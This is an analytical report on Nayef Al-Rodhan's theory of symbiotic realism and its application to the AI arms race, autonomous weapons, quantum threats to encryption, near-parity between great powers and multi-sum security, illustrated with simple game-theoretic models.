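# Nayef Al-Rodhan on AI, emerging technologies and international security

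## Al-Rodhan and his theory of symbiotic realism

Symbiotic realism is a theory of international relations. Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher and former neurosurgeon at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), set it out in a 2007 book and has revised it several times since. He regards people as emotional and self-interested, and extends that view to states. He concludes that states now depend on one another so heavily that no government can secure its country's lasting interests without reconciling them with those of others. He applies the theory to artificial intelligence, outer space and the rivalry between the United States and China.

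Al-Rodhan came to world politics from medicine. According to *Professor Nayef Al-Rodhan*, the biography on his website, Sustainable History, he trained in neurosurgery at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and earned a PhD in 1988 on brain receptors that help dull pain. He then held a fellowship at Yale and joined the faculty of Harvard Medical School in 1995. He turned to philosophy and international relations in 2002 and joined GCSP in 2006, where he directs the Geopolitics and Global Futures Department. He is also an honorary fellow of St Antony's College, Oxford, and a senior research fellow at the University of London's Institute of Philosophy. According to his site, he has published 25 books and more than 350 articles. Many of the articles are essays for general readers in outlets such as the blog of the American Philosophical Association, *The Montreal Review*, *Global Policy* and the World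 Economic Forum's website.

### The terms he works with

In international relations, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce order. It does not imply chaos. A government whose neighbour breaks a treaty cannot turn to a court backed by police, as a shopkeeper cheated by a supplier can. *Realism* is the school of thought that explains world politics by states' pursuit of power and security under anarchy. In *A Neuro-Philosophy Of Global Order* (2019), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Al-Rodhan calls realism the dominant theory of the Cold War decades.

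Realists disagree about where the struggle for power comes from. Classical realists of the mid-twentieth century, above all Hans Morgenthau, traced it to human nature. Structural realists trace it to anarchy. They argue that very different governments behave alike because nobody else will protect them. Kenneth Waltz founded this school in 1979, and John Mearsheimer is its best-known living member. Mearsheimer's version, offensive realism, adds that great powers try to dominate their regions because they can never be sure of a rival's intentions. In *Offensive ideas*, the political scientist Harald Edinger (2022) describes the division between classical and structural realists and argues that structural realists rely on assumptions about human fear more than they admit.

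Fear under anarchy produces the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. A government that buys missiles to deter an attack cannot prove that it will never use them to launch one. Its neighbour therefore buys missiles too, which leaves both countries poorer and no safer.

In a *zero-sum* contest, one side's gain is another's loss, as when two states claim the same island. *Multi-sum* is Al-Rodhan's word for outcomes in which all sides can gain, though unequally. Whether leaders will accept such an outcome depends on whether they focus on *absolute gains*, which are what a state gains in itself, or *relative gains*, which are what it gains compared with a rival. Suppose a trade deal would raise one country's income by 5 per cent and its rival's by 10. Both would gain in absolute terms, but the first country's income would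 fall relative to its rival's. If its leaders think the rival will spend the extra wealth on weapons, they may refuse to sign. Realists expect leaders to reason this way, but Al-Rodhan wants them to do it less.

### From the brain to the state

Al-Rodhan's *Symbiotic Realism* (2025), a paper in *Frontiers in Political Science*, is the fullest recent statement of the theory. The journal classes it as "Hypothesis and Theory", and the label fits. Al-Rodhan combines existing findings from neuroscience, psychology and evolutionary biology with existing theories of international relations, and he presents no new data. Part of his method, which he calls empirical triangulation, is to apply the framework to a range of political cases. The cases serve as illustrations, and he gives no rule for choosing them and does not say what sort of case would count against the theory.

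Al-Rodhan calls his account of individuals *emotional amoral egoism*. It holds that emotion drives people, their morals are malleable, and they put themselves first. "Amoral" here means that people are born neither moral nor immoral and acquire a moral compass from experience and circumstance, as he explained in an interview, Research Outreach's *Transdisciplinary philosophy* (2025). He thinks they do have innate survival instincts, however, so he rejects John Locke's blank slate and speaks of a "predisposed tabula rasa". The support for this account is uneven. The 2025 paper draws on work by neuroscientists to support its claim that emotion and thought are entangled, but Al-Rodhan cites his own 2021 book for the claim that brain imaging shows concern for the self taking precedence over concern for others.

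Al-Rodhan uses the name *Neuro P5* for five motives that steer behaviour: power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanency, which covers both survival and legacy. They work through the mesolimbic reward system, a set of brain circuits with three functions. Wanting is the anticipation of a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. Learning links the reward to whatever came before it, and the hippocampus helps store the memory, so that the person repeats the behaviour. Dopamine rises in a region called the nucleus accumbens both when a reward arrives and when a cue predicts one. Al-Rodhan claims that people get this gratification from immaterial things like status and command, as well as from food or sex.

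He discusses power at greatest length, drawing on psychological research that links it with overconfidence and a weaker grasp of other people's points of view. He infers that leaders without checks grow reckless. His evidence for the rest of the list is weaker. For profit, he cites an estimate that competition over natural resources helped to motivate at least 40 per cent of conflicts *within* states over sixty years, but that figure concerns civil wars and is weak evidence of how governments treat each other. For pleasure, he suggests that a nation that prizes individual freedom may enjoy policies that extend it, an idea that seems broad enough to cover any policy. The list has also changed. A December 2025 essay on the GCSP website, also called *Symbiotic Realism* (2025), replaces permanency with prestige, but GCSP's *Why Human Progress Needs "Manageable Sub-Critical Disorder"* (2026),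 available by August 2026, includes permanency again.

Al-Rodhan argues that states are emotional amoral egoists because humans are, and the rest of his theory depends on this claim. Shared history and rituals such as memorial days give citizens common emotions, which governments act on. He considers fear the most dangerous of these emotions and points to experimental work in which the mere possibility of an attack made people strike first. He calls this fear-induced pre-emptive aggression. It amounts to a psychological explanation of why the security dilemma is so hard to escape.

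He sets these emotional states in a world that seven forces are changing:

- disruptive technologies, with AI as a leading example, since he thinks fear and pride push governments to deploy it too early
- the growing reach of non-state actors, from companies to armed groups
- new arenas of rivalry, chiefly cyberspace and outer space
- risks to civilisation as a whole, such as pandemics and engineered organisms
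- the use of trade and finance as weapons
- cultural and historical grievances within and across borders
- human nature, which shapes how people respond to the other six

Al-Rodhan's original theory, set out in his 2007 book, also titled *Symbiotic Realism*, had only four facets: the neurobiology of human nature, global anarchy, instant connectivity and interdependence.

Al-Rodhan draws a hopeful conclusion from this rather grim picture because countries are interdependent. They share supply chains, orbits and diseases, so a state that weakens a rival tends to suffer in time from the poorer, more dangerous world that results. To secure its lasting interests, a state must therefore reconcile them to some extent with the interests of others. Al-Rodhan expects rivalry to continue, but he wants it to take the form of *non-conflictual competition*, in which states seek advantage through achievement,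 such as by racing to cure a disease, without weakening, excluding or harming their rivals. His five dimensions of security and nine "dignity needs" set out what he thinks governments would have to provide.

Al-Rodhan argues that states can shift away from narrow self-interest because emotion influences them. The weakness in this argument is that the same malleable morals could also lead a government deeper into zero-sum rivalry, and his own remarks about fear and power suggest that they often do. He relies on deliberate effort to shape political judgement for the hopeful outcome, and he acknowledges that the theory is strongly prescriptive. An earlier book chapter, OpenMind's *The Future of International Relations*, opens with Morgenthau's view that international relations is something to be changed as well as understood.

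### What he takes from other schools

Al-Rodhan keeps realism's ideas about anarchy, self-interest, the importance of power and uncertainty about others' intentions. He drops its view of states as unemotional calculators, and quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on realism's difficulty in explaining foolish or self-defeating behaviour. In 2023 he reviewed *How States Think*, that year's book by Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato on the rationality of foreign policy. He presents his difference with realists as mostly one of emphasis, arguing that they give emotion too little weight.

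Liberal theorists of international relations hold that trade, institutions and shared norms allow states to cooperate for mutual benefit. Al-Rodhan agrees that states are interdependent and can benefit mutually, but he rejects the hope that cooperation alone can replace competition. He also thinks liberals underrate how readily governments use financial and information networks for coercion. Constructivists explain what states do by ideas, norms and identities. Al-Rodhan agrees that norms matter but objects that constructivists treat people as blank slates. In his view, all humans share the neural basis of fear, joy and anger, while culture affects how they express these emotions.

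### Can emotions scale up?

Al-Rodhan draws conclusions about governments from evidence that is largely about individual people. In *Theory of Irrational Politics* (2021), Edinger lists the "scaling up" of emotion among four problems that face classical realism and the whole study of international relations. A state has no brain of its own, so its behavior cannot be read directly from neuroscience. Ten frightened ministers may choose an aggressive policy, choose a timid one, or delay, and knowing how fear works in each of their brains does not reveal whose fear will shape the decision. Edinger still wants analysts of foreign policy to start from the human being and borrow from the life sciences, and Al-Rodhan cites him on the scaling-up problem.

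The answer in the 2025 paper is group emotion. People who share a history and a culture identify with each other, and emotions then emerge that cannot be reduced to what any one of them feels. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, fear led people who normally disagreed to agree quickly. This description is plausible, but it weakens the argument from neuroscience. If group emotions cannot be reduced to individual experience, the reward system of an individual brain can explain them only in part. Much of the explanation must then come from schools, ceremonies and national memory, which constructivists already study.

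Al-Rodhan gave a different answer in the GCSP essay of August 2026. He writes that states do not have brains, but human beings make every strategic decision, and their evolved neurobiology shapes their judgement. Institutions then aggregate these responses into the behaviour of a state. He calls the connection causal, not merely metaphorical. This is a better answer because nobody disputes that people make the decisions. It also places emotion in individuals again, after the 2025 paper had moved it outside them. The remaining difficulty is how institutions aggregate the responses. Al-Rodhan does not explain whose responses count, how heavily, or when procedure cancels them out. Later in the essay, he writes of states that feel humiliated and enter a "survival mode" without having resolved this difficulty.

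Other writers have tried to explain how individual emotions come to shape a state's behaviour. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *The Wider View* argues that an autocrat's emotions matter greatly because so few people share in the decision, which suggests that emotions shape state behaviour most easily where one person rules. *Fear in International Relations*, an essay on the E-International Relations website, describes how a state can remain fearful without having a brain of its own. A frightening episode leaves behind military doctrines, routines and expectations. Officials trained in them tend to filter out reassuring news about the old enemy, so the fear outlives the threat. On any of these accounts, emotions remain hard to measure, because leaders' brains are not scanned while they govern and leaders can feign anger or fear.

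Al-Rodhan comes closest to this kind of detail when he argues that accountability and expert advice restrain a leader's appetite for power. He mostly writes about states in general, but this argument implies that his theory should be about particular leaders and institutions, with different expectations for a dictatorship and for a cabinet government.

### Russia's war in Ukraine

His most developed case is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Many commentators had thought an attack unlikely because Moscow would lose more than it gained. Al-Rodhan argues that they overlooked the motives of power, pride and permanency. He points to resentment over the Soviet collapse and Russia's lost standing, perceived threats after the 2014 change of government in Kyiv (which he calls a coup), and Ukraine's possible membership of NATO. He sees permanency in the old ambition for a lasting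 union of the Eastern Slavic peoples and in official praise for Peter the Great.

This improves on strict structural realism. As Edinger observes, a shift in the balance of power can show why Russia was *able* to attack, but not why its leaders wanted to. However, classical realists already had most of Al-Rodhan's explanation. Morgenthau wrote about prestige, and about rulers who chase it for personal glory at the nation's expense. Edinger builds on him to explain the war through anger at denied status and Vladimir Putin's fear of popular revolution. His account is more detailed than Al-Rodhan's. For example, it distinguishes resentment, which is directed at those with higher standing, from contempt, which is directed at those with lower standing and is more dangerous because it shuts out the other side's point of view. Edinger also asks why a leader who craves recognition from the West would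 do the thing most certain to outrage it, a question Al-Rodhan does not address.

Others make the same case for the older tradition. Kirshner argues in *Classical Realism in World Politics* that nobody can understand how states will behave without knowing the lessons most prominent in their historical memories. *Mearsheimer, Realism, and the Ukraine War* concludes that classical and neoclassical realism explain Putin's decision more convincingly than Mearsheimer's theory does. Emotion was also an early subject of study. Van Rythoven (2021) shows in *Walter Lippmann, emotion, and the history of international theory* that Lippmann had already spent decades after the First World War on emotion, mass politics and foreign policy, although Roland Bleiker and Emma Hutchison, on whom Al-Rodhan relies, complained in *Fear no more* (2008) that few scholars examined the fear central to the security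 dilemma.

Al-Rodhan's theory is also not alone in drawing on biology. Edinger describes 2016 work by Dominic Johnson and Bradley Thayer, who argue that evolution predisposed humans to self-help, power-seeking and fear of outsiders. They take this as support for offensive realism, a far bleaker doctrine than Al-Rodhan's, so similar premises about human nature can evidently lead to opposite advice.

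Al-Rodhan cites three commentators who misjudged Russia in early 2022, but he cites no forecast of his own from before the invasion. His five motives could explain either invasion or restraint. If Putin had held back, permanency in the sense of survival would have explained his decision. The same criticism applies to structural realists, since some attribute Russian aggression to growing strength and others to decline.

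Independent reviews or critiques of symbiotic realism are hard to find. The endorsement on Al-Rodhan's website for the 2007 edition of *Symbiotic Realism* came from Theodor Winkler, then director of another Geneva security institute, who called the book an important contribution.

The August 2026 essay claims that states that feel secure, recognised and included are more likely to compete productively. Researchers could test this by comparing rivals of similar strength that received different degrees of recognition. Scholars of status made a similar argument earlier, though. Edinger recounts that in 2010, four years before Russia annexed Crimea, Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko warned that continued indifference to Russia's status aspirations would feed a sense of humiliation among its elites and might lead to further conflict.

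## The AI race and the case for near-parity between great powers

Al-Rodhan thinks that fear and pride drive governments to race for AI and use it before it is safe. His remedy is *near-parity*, a rough balance of capabilities among the great powers. He thinks this would make agreements possible, because no state could impose its will on the others without suffering consequences.

### How AI became strategic in his work

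*The Politics of Emerging Strategic Technologies* (2011) gives AI one twenty-page chapter, after chapters on energy, genomics, materials science and four other fields. Al-Rodhan defines an emerging strategic technology as one that rests on well-understood science and already has some uses, but whose full potential is still untapped. He expected such technologies to reshape geopolitics and wanted governments to write legal and ethical rules early. The second half of the book, however, is about using them to enhance human bodies and minds.

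By April 2015, Al-Rodhan was treating AI as a security problem of its own. In *The Security Implications and Existential Crossroads of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, he gives the reason that AI can learn and evolve without human input. He expects leaders to find it easier to win support for a war when machines replace soldiers. He also expects countries that can afford AI to lose fewer people in battle than countries that cannot, which would deepen existing inequalities. Some of his evidence is poor. He cites the hackers who brought down Tunisian government websites in 2011 as a demonstration of what AI programs could already do, but they flooded the sites with traffic, which takes no AI.

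*On Artificial Intelligence and Meta-Geopolitics*, an earlier essay by Al-Rodhan for the *Fletcher Forum*, covers more than the military uses of AI. By "meta-geopolitics" he means measuring a state's power by its domestic politics, economy and diplomacy as well as its armed forces. He finds AI in use in all of these areas, with examples ranging from fraud detection in banks to American analysis of voting patterns at the United Nations. In August 2022, he warned in *The Race for AI, Quantum Supremacy*, published by Modern Diplomacy, that the superpowers were close to a full AI arms race. He argued that growth in rich countries had followed computing power for half a century, so a state that mastered AI and quantum computing could dominate world politics.

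### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that technology confers power. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) supports this claim, describing AI as a general-purpose technology that states use in military, civilian and information work. The chapter adds that the rivalry increasingly depends on chips, data centres and how well institutions adopt AI. A country with excellent models could therefore gain little from them if its army and companies were slow to use them.

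Al-Rodhan argues that if a government might gain superior weapons through AI, its rivals feel threatened and build their own to keep the balance. He cites a count in which eight of the eleven countries with the most relevant capabilities are in the Asia-Pacific, a region full of security dilemmas.

Al-Rodhan argues that fear and pride push governments to deploy AI too early. His main example is the autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without human intervention. He warns that such weapons behave unpredictably in complex combat. Suppose an army has a drone that still sometimes mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. Another year of testing might fix the fault, but its commanders believe that a rival will field its own drones within months, so they deploy theirs. The drone may then kill farmers or hit a power station.

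Better image recognition would not remove every risk. The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who wants to destroy a bridge must weigh the delay to enemy supplies against the lives of the people crossing it, and the two have no common unit of measurement. Al-Rodhan doubts that an algorithm without moral agency or a grasp of context can make this judgement. In his 2015 essay, he added that a robot soldier might pass a version of the Turing test, a test of human-like intelligence, and still fail to spare civilians.

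Finally, states compromise on safety and morals. Al-Rodhan thinks their morals are malleable, so he expects them to set their standards aside when power or prestige is at stake. They also stop sharing information, which makes it harder to manage the dangers they all face.

Al-Rodhan's argument is weakest in its step from fear of a rival to early deployment. Generals have a selfish reason to reject a weapon that might fire on their own troops, and a government can fear accidents as well as rivals. His conclusion follows only when fear of the rival outweighs these concerns, and he does not explain how to tell when it will.

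### What his psychology adds

Most of this argument does not depend on neuroscience. The security dilemma explains why two calm governments that only want to be safe would both build AI weapons. It can also explain why they would deploy them early, since a government that expects to lose everything by coming second may reasonably accept a high risk of malfunction.

Al-Rodhan's account of pride adds to explanations of the race based on security alone. A government that cares about status may chase a technological first that does nothing for its security, as he thinks both superpowers did in the space race. His account of power adds that overconfident leaders will underestimate the risks of a new weapon even when nobody threatens them.

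His most distinctive addition is fear-induced pre-emptive aggression, the claim that fear makes states want to attack as well as arm. He relies on a 2013 experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, in which a player could strike a partner by paying a small sum to take a larger one and leave the partner unable to strike back. Both players did best if neither struck. Players struck far more often when the partner could also strike than when the partner could not, which suggests that they acted out of fear rather than greed.

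The experiment does not show whether emotion or calculation was responsible. A calm player who expects a nervous partner to strike would also strike first, and the economist Thomas Schelling described this reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1960. Al-Rodhan's version would add to Schelling's account if states attacked even when they had evidence that they could safely wait. Under his version, a recently humiliated government would also react more violently to a rival's AI progress than a secure one facing the same gap. He has not tested either prediction.

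### Could one state break everyone's encryption?

In his Modern Diplomacy essay, Al-Rodhan writes that if one state alone achieved quantum supremacy, it would "break every encryption of other states". Physicists use "quantum supremacy" for a more modest achievement, in which a quantum computer does a task, even a useless one, that no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. Google announced such a result in 2019, but it did not break any encryption, so Al-Rodhan evidently means a much more powerful machine.

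Such a machine would threaten *public-key encryption*, which lets two computers with no prior contact establish a secret key over an open line. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but there is no publicly known efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer do this. The two computers then use their shared key to scramble messages with *symmetric encryption*, which quantum computers would weaken much less and which longer keys can protect. But an eavesdropper who had recorded the original key exchange could still work out the key with a quantum computer and read the messages that followed. A state that delivers its keys by courier would avoid this problem.

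"Every encryption" is therefore too strong, although much of the internet's traffic would be exposed. Al-Rodhan was somewhat more careful in *Quantum Computing and Global Security* (2015), which concentrates on public-key encryption, though he also writes of cracking any system in the world. He observed there that science is collaborative and that nobody could be sure which nation would benefit from the research. That is a good reason to doubt that one state would be the only one with such a machine for long.

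States can also defend themselves with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose its first such algorithms in July 2022, a month before Al-Rodhan's essay appeared, and issued standards in 2024. But replacing the old systems takes years. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a guide from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, compares the job to changing every lock in a city while the city keeps running. The new methods also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored to decrypt later.

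As of late 2026, no publicly known quantum computer could break the encryption in common use. SIPRI's *Military and security dimensions of quantum technologies* (2025) reported that many quantum systems still faced basic engineering problems, including scaling up and correcting errors. AI, however, put new pressure on encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

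Three days before that statement, the NSA (2026) had urged an immediate move to post-quantum methods, citing AI companies' discoveries as well as quantum computing. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Otto connects the NSA's warning with papers that Anthropic released that week on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but the joint statement calls the two matters unrelated. The papers offer no practical way to break the standards, but they left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

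These events support part of Al-Rodhan's fear. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government what they had found and are withholding their methods, so one government may for a time know of weaknesses that others do not. *Q Day and the international legal order* (2026) recalls how Britain broke Germany's Enigma code in the Second World War and could secretly read messages the Germans thought were secure. Such an advantage can be very large, but it lasts only until the other side changes its codes.

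### Near-parity as the remedy

Hegemonic stability theory holds that peace is safest when one dominant state can enforce order, while balance-of-power theory holds that peace depends on no state being able to dominate. In *Taming the Animus Dominandi and Escaping Thucydides’s Trap* (2025), whose title borrows Morgenthau's Latin phrase for the urge to dominate, Al-Rodhan sides with the second theory in arguing for near-parity. He argues that unopposed powers have historically overreached, which he attributes to the recklessness he expects of leaders without checks, and that comparable powers have to negotiate because none can dictate terms to the others.

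Al-Rodhan's main example is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Both the United States and the Soviet Union could have put them there, and he argues that each gave up the option because it knew the other could retaliate. He thinks a similar balance produced the nuclear arms agreements.

The history of those agreements supports him only in part. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once controls were working, and no state could veto punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Al-Rodhan would expect this, since the United States would not disarm first and the Soviet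 Union would not accept permanent inferiority. But the plan might have failed anyway because of Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors.

The 1963 test ban is harder for Al-Rodhan to explain. The United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000, yet they agreed with Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and radioactive fallout had alarmed their citizens. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Even the Outer Space Treaty came when the United States had over three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and both sides gave up little by signing it, since ground-based missiles were more useful than bombs in orbit.

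The agreements of 1972, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), fit his theory best. The talks opened in 1969, as the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles. The two governments limited missile defences and froze their numbers of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. American advantages in bombers and in missiles with several warheads made up for the difference. The agreements did not limit those multiple warheads, and both sides kept adding them.

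Parity thus helped the superpowers agree on ceilings, but it was not necessary for every agreement. In 1963 and 1967 it was enough that each side could do the other terrible harm and could check compliance from outside. These cases also involved only two superpowers, whereas Al-Rodhan wants balance among several. Waltz, whose theory Al-Rodhan summarises in the same essay, thought a system with two great powers was more stable than one with many.

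### The danger on the way to parity

Al-Rodhan's own account has a more serious difficulty. *Thucydides's Trap* is the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. Allison counted sixteen such rivalries over five hundred years and found that twelve ended in war, though critics dispute how he chose and classified them. Al-Rodhan attributes the trap to fear-induced pre-emptive aggression, in which established powers are so used to their position that they see a challenger as a threat to their existence.

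Al-Rodhan therefore treats a challenger's approach to parity as both a remedy for war and a trigger for it. He writes that the Thucydides Trap remains a source of instability as other countries try to catch up with the United States. The natural reply is that near-parity is dangerous to approach but safe once reached. The Cold War gives this some support, since it is one of Allison's four rivalries that avoided war. But nothing keeps a rising power from moving past parity, and a declining power may prefer to act while it still can.

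Al-Rodhan adds that near-parity will bring agreements only if leaders also abandon zero-sum thinking, a condition that might resolve the difficulty. But leaders who abandoned it might reach agreements without parity, and parity may only frighten those who don't. The leading state also doesn't want near-parity. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

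### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer another way to stop one state from winning outright. They argue that states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking. A threatened government could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a rival's training runs and go as far as bombing its data centres. They argue that this threat would deter any government from making the attempt, and they call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

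Like Al-Rodhan, they want to prevent domination, but their proposal does not require equal capabilities. A country well behind in AI could still deter the leader if it could damage the leader's data centres. That is closer to the position in 1963, when the weaker superpower could already do unacceptable harm. But the proposal is alarming on Al-Rodhan's view of human nature, because it relies on frightened governments to attack only when they should.

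Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might miss a breakthrough or attack a project that posed no threat. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 illustrate this, since they came from models that the companies had not released. Near-parity has the same weakness, because a government that cannot see its rival's best AI cannot know whether the two are level, whereas satellites could count missile silos.

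### How close are the United States and China?

How close China is to the United States in AI depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. The gap in computing power is much wider. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, Epoch's researchers found that about 75 per cent of the measured capacity was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, although their data covered only a minority of the world's total.

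China is thus fairly close in public models and far behind in the hardware needed to train and run them. Al-Rodhan does not say how small a gap counts as near-parity, so it is unclear under his theory whether the two countries have reached it. A lag of several months might matter little if progress were slow, but it could mean a large and growing difference in capability if AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

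## Multi-sum and transcultural security: whether rival states can all gain

Al-Rodhan thinks two governments with equally good AI would be wrong to treat each other's every advance as a loss, because security is not a fixed amount that states must divide. He starts from the *multi-sum security principle*, the claim that lasting security has five interdependent dimensions: human, environmental, national, transnational and transcultural. *The Five Dimensions of Global Security* (Al-Rodhan, 2007) combines this classification with the idea that justice is a precondition of security.

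*Unlocking Human Capacity for Equitable Peace in an Anarchic and Hierarchical World* (GCSP, 2025) gives his one-line definition of each dimension. The AI examples in this table are this report's illustrations, not his.

| Dimension | Concern | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The dignity, rights and well-being of individuals | A faulty fraud-detection system cuts off a family's benefits |
| Environmental | The biosphere and the conditions that sustain life | Data centres drain the water of a dry region |
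| National | The safety and sovereignty of states | A hostile government uses AI to break into a power grid |
| Transnational | Threats that cross borders, such as terrorism and pandemics | Terrorists use an AI model to help engineer a virus |
| Transcultural | Peaceful coexistence among cultural groups | A fake video shows members of one religion burning another's holy book |

Harm in one dimension tends to spread to others. Al-Rodhan's example is environmental damage, which weakens states by driving people from their homes and causing hunger and unrest. But a gain in one dimension can also harm another. A government might use the same AI surveillance to catch terrorists and then to persecute a minority. Al-Rodhan would answer that security without justice does not last. In BBVA OpenMind's *Symbiotic Realism, Multi-Sum Security and Just Power* (2019), he denies that this view is optimistic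 and calls it the most pragmatic approach to long-term stability. He may be right over decades, but the principle does not rank the dimensions, so it gives little help to a minister who must choose between them now.

Al-Rodhan presents transcultural security as his addition and acknowledges that most existing theories cover the other four dimensions in some way. In an endorsement on the web page for *The Five Dimensions of Global Security*, Pál Dunay, director of the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, said instead that the most important new element was justice.

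### Competing without harming the rival

In the August 2026 GCSP essay, Al-Rodhan contrasts non-conflictual competition with a conflictual kind that weakens, excludes or harms rivals. He regards competition as inevitable and often useful, citing Norman Triplett's 1898 observation that cyclists rode faster against others than alone against the clock. He names "trusted artificial intelligence" as a worthy goal for non-conflictual competition, because the winner gains prestige and everyone else gets something useful.

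This differs from the cooperation that liberals recommend. A liberal might want the United States and China to pool their researchers in one laboratory, while Al-Rodhan would be content for two national laboratories, both driven by pride, to race to build the most reliable medical AI. His emphasis has changed since *The Three Pillars of Sustainable National Security in a Transnational World* (Al-Rodhan, 2009), which described symbiotic realism as mutual cooperation that brings absolute gains.

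American controls on the export of advanced chips to China are conflictual by this definition, since they work by exclusion. Other cases are harder to classify. Al-Rodhan praises the economist Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction", in which new technologies and firms displace old ones, but the telephone harmed telegraph companies. He must therefore mean that a competitor may hurt a rival by doing better, though not by sabotage or exclusion. Even then, the advances that make an AI system reliable enough to trust in a hospital may also make weapons more reliable. A rival would have reason to worry although nobody had tried to harm it, which is the security dilemma again.

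### A race that depends on trust

A simple game shows when two rivals can both gain. States A and B each choose to hold back on deploying AI or to rush. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back, which gets it 4, than by rushing, which gets it 3. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and only 1 by holding back, so it does better to rush. The same is true for B. Restraint by both and rushing by both are therefore each stable, because neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Which one results depends on what each state expects of the other. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

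Now suppose that each state also cares about its lead. It values an outcome at its own payoff plus *k* times the difference, its own payoff minus its rival's. When both make the same choice there is no lead, so those values stay at 4 and 2. A state that rushes alone leads by 2, so it values that outcome at 3 + 2*k*, while the state left behind values it at 1 − 2*k*. If *k* is above 0.5, 3 + 2*k* exceeds 4, and rushing against a restrained rival becomes the better choice. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state rushes whatever the other does and both end up with 2, although both would prefer 4.

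Even when *k* is small enough for restraint by both to be stable, it raises the amount of trust that restraint requires. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − 2*k*)(1 − *p*) and rushing is worth (3 + 2*k*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.5 + *k*, so a state with a *k* of 0.3 needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

### The relative-gains objection

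The *k* comes from the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who argued that liberals had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. Grieco (1988) held in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that a government will refuse or leave an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own absolute gains would be large. He thought *k* was above zero even between allies.

This objection applies to multi-sum security because Al-Rodhan accepts that states may gain unequally. In the 2019 BBVA OpenMind essay, he associates relative gains with zero-sum games, but concern about relative gains can also prevent a deal that would make both sides richer. Al-Rodhan therefore cannot answer Grieco just by showing that the states' combined gains can grow.

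Some disputes also leave little room for both sides to gain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point (2024)*, a blog post, gives the example of India and China. If India accepts the status quo, China keeps what it has and India gets less than it wants, even if goodwill follows. A lead in military AI is more like this dispute than like a new medicine, because two states cannot both be ahead.

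Grieco's argument has weaknesses too. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) shows that Grieco's formula allows some deals that his verbal rule rejects. Suppose a deal gives one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule, the first state should refuse because its partner gains 35 more. But with a *k* of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is still better than nothing. Lieshout also points out that the decision depends on what happens without a deal. A state will let an ally gain far more than itself if the alliance saves it from destruction by a common enemy. Two governments equally afraid of losing control of AI might accept an unequal agreement for the same reason.

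But Lieshout also argues that differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in their gains. If he is right, near-parity could make the United States and China more anxious about small advantages just when Al-Rodhan expects them to reach agreements.

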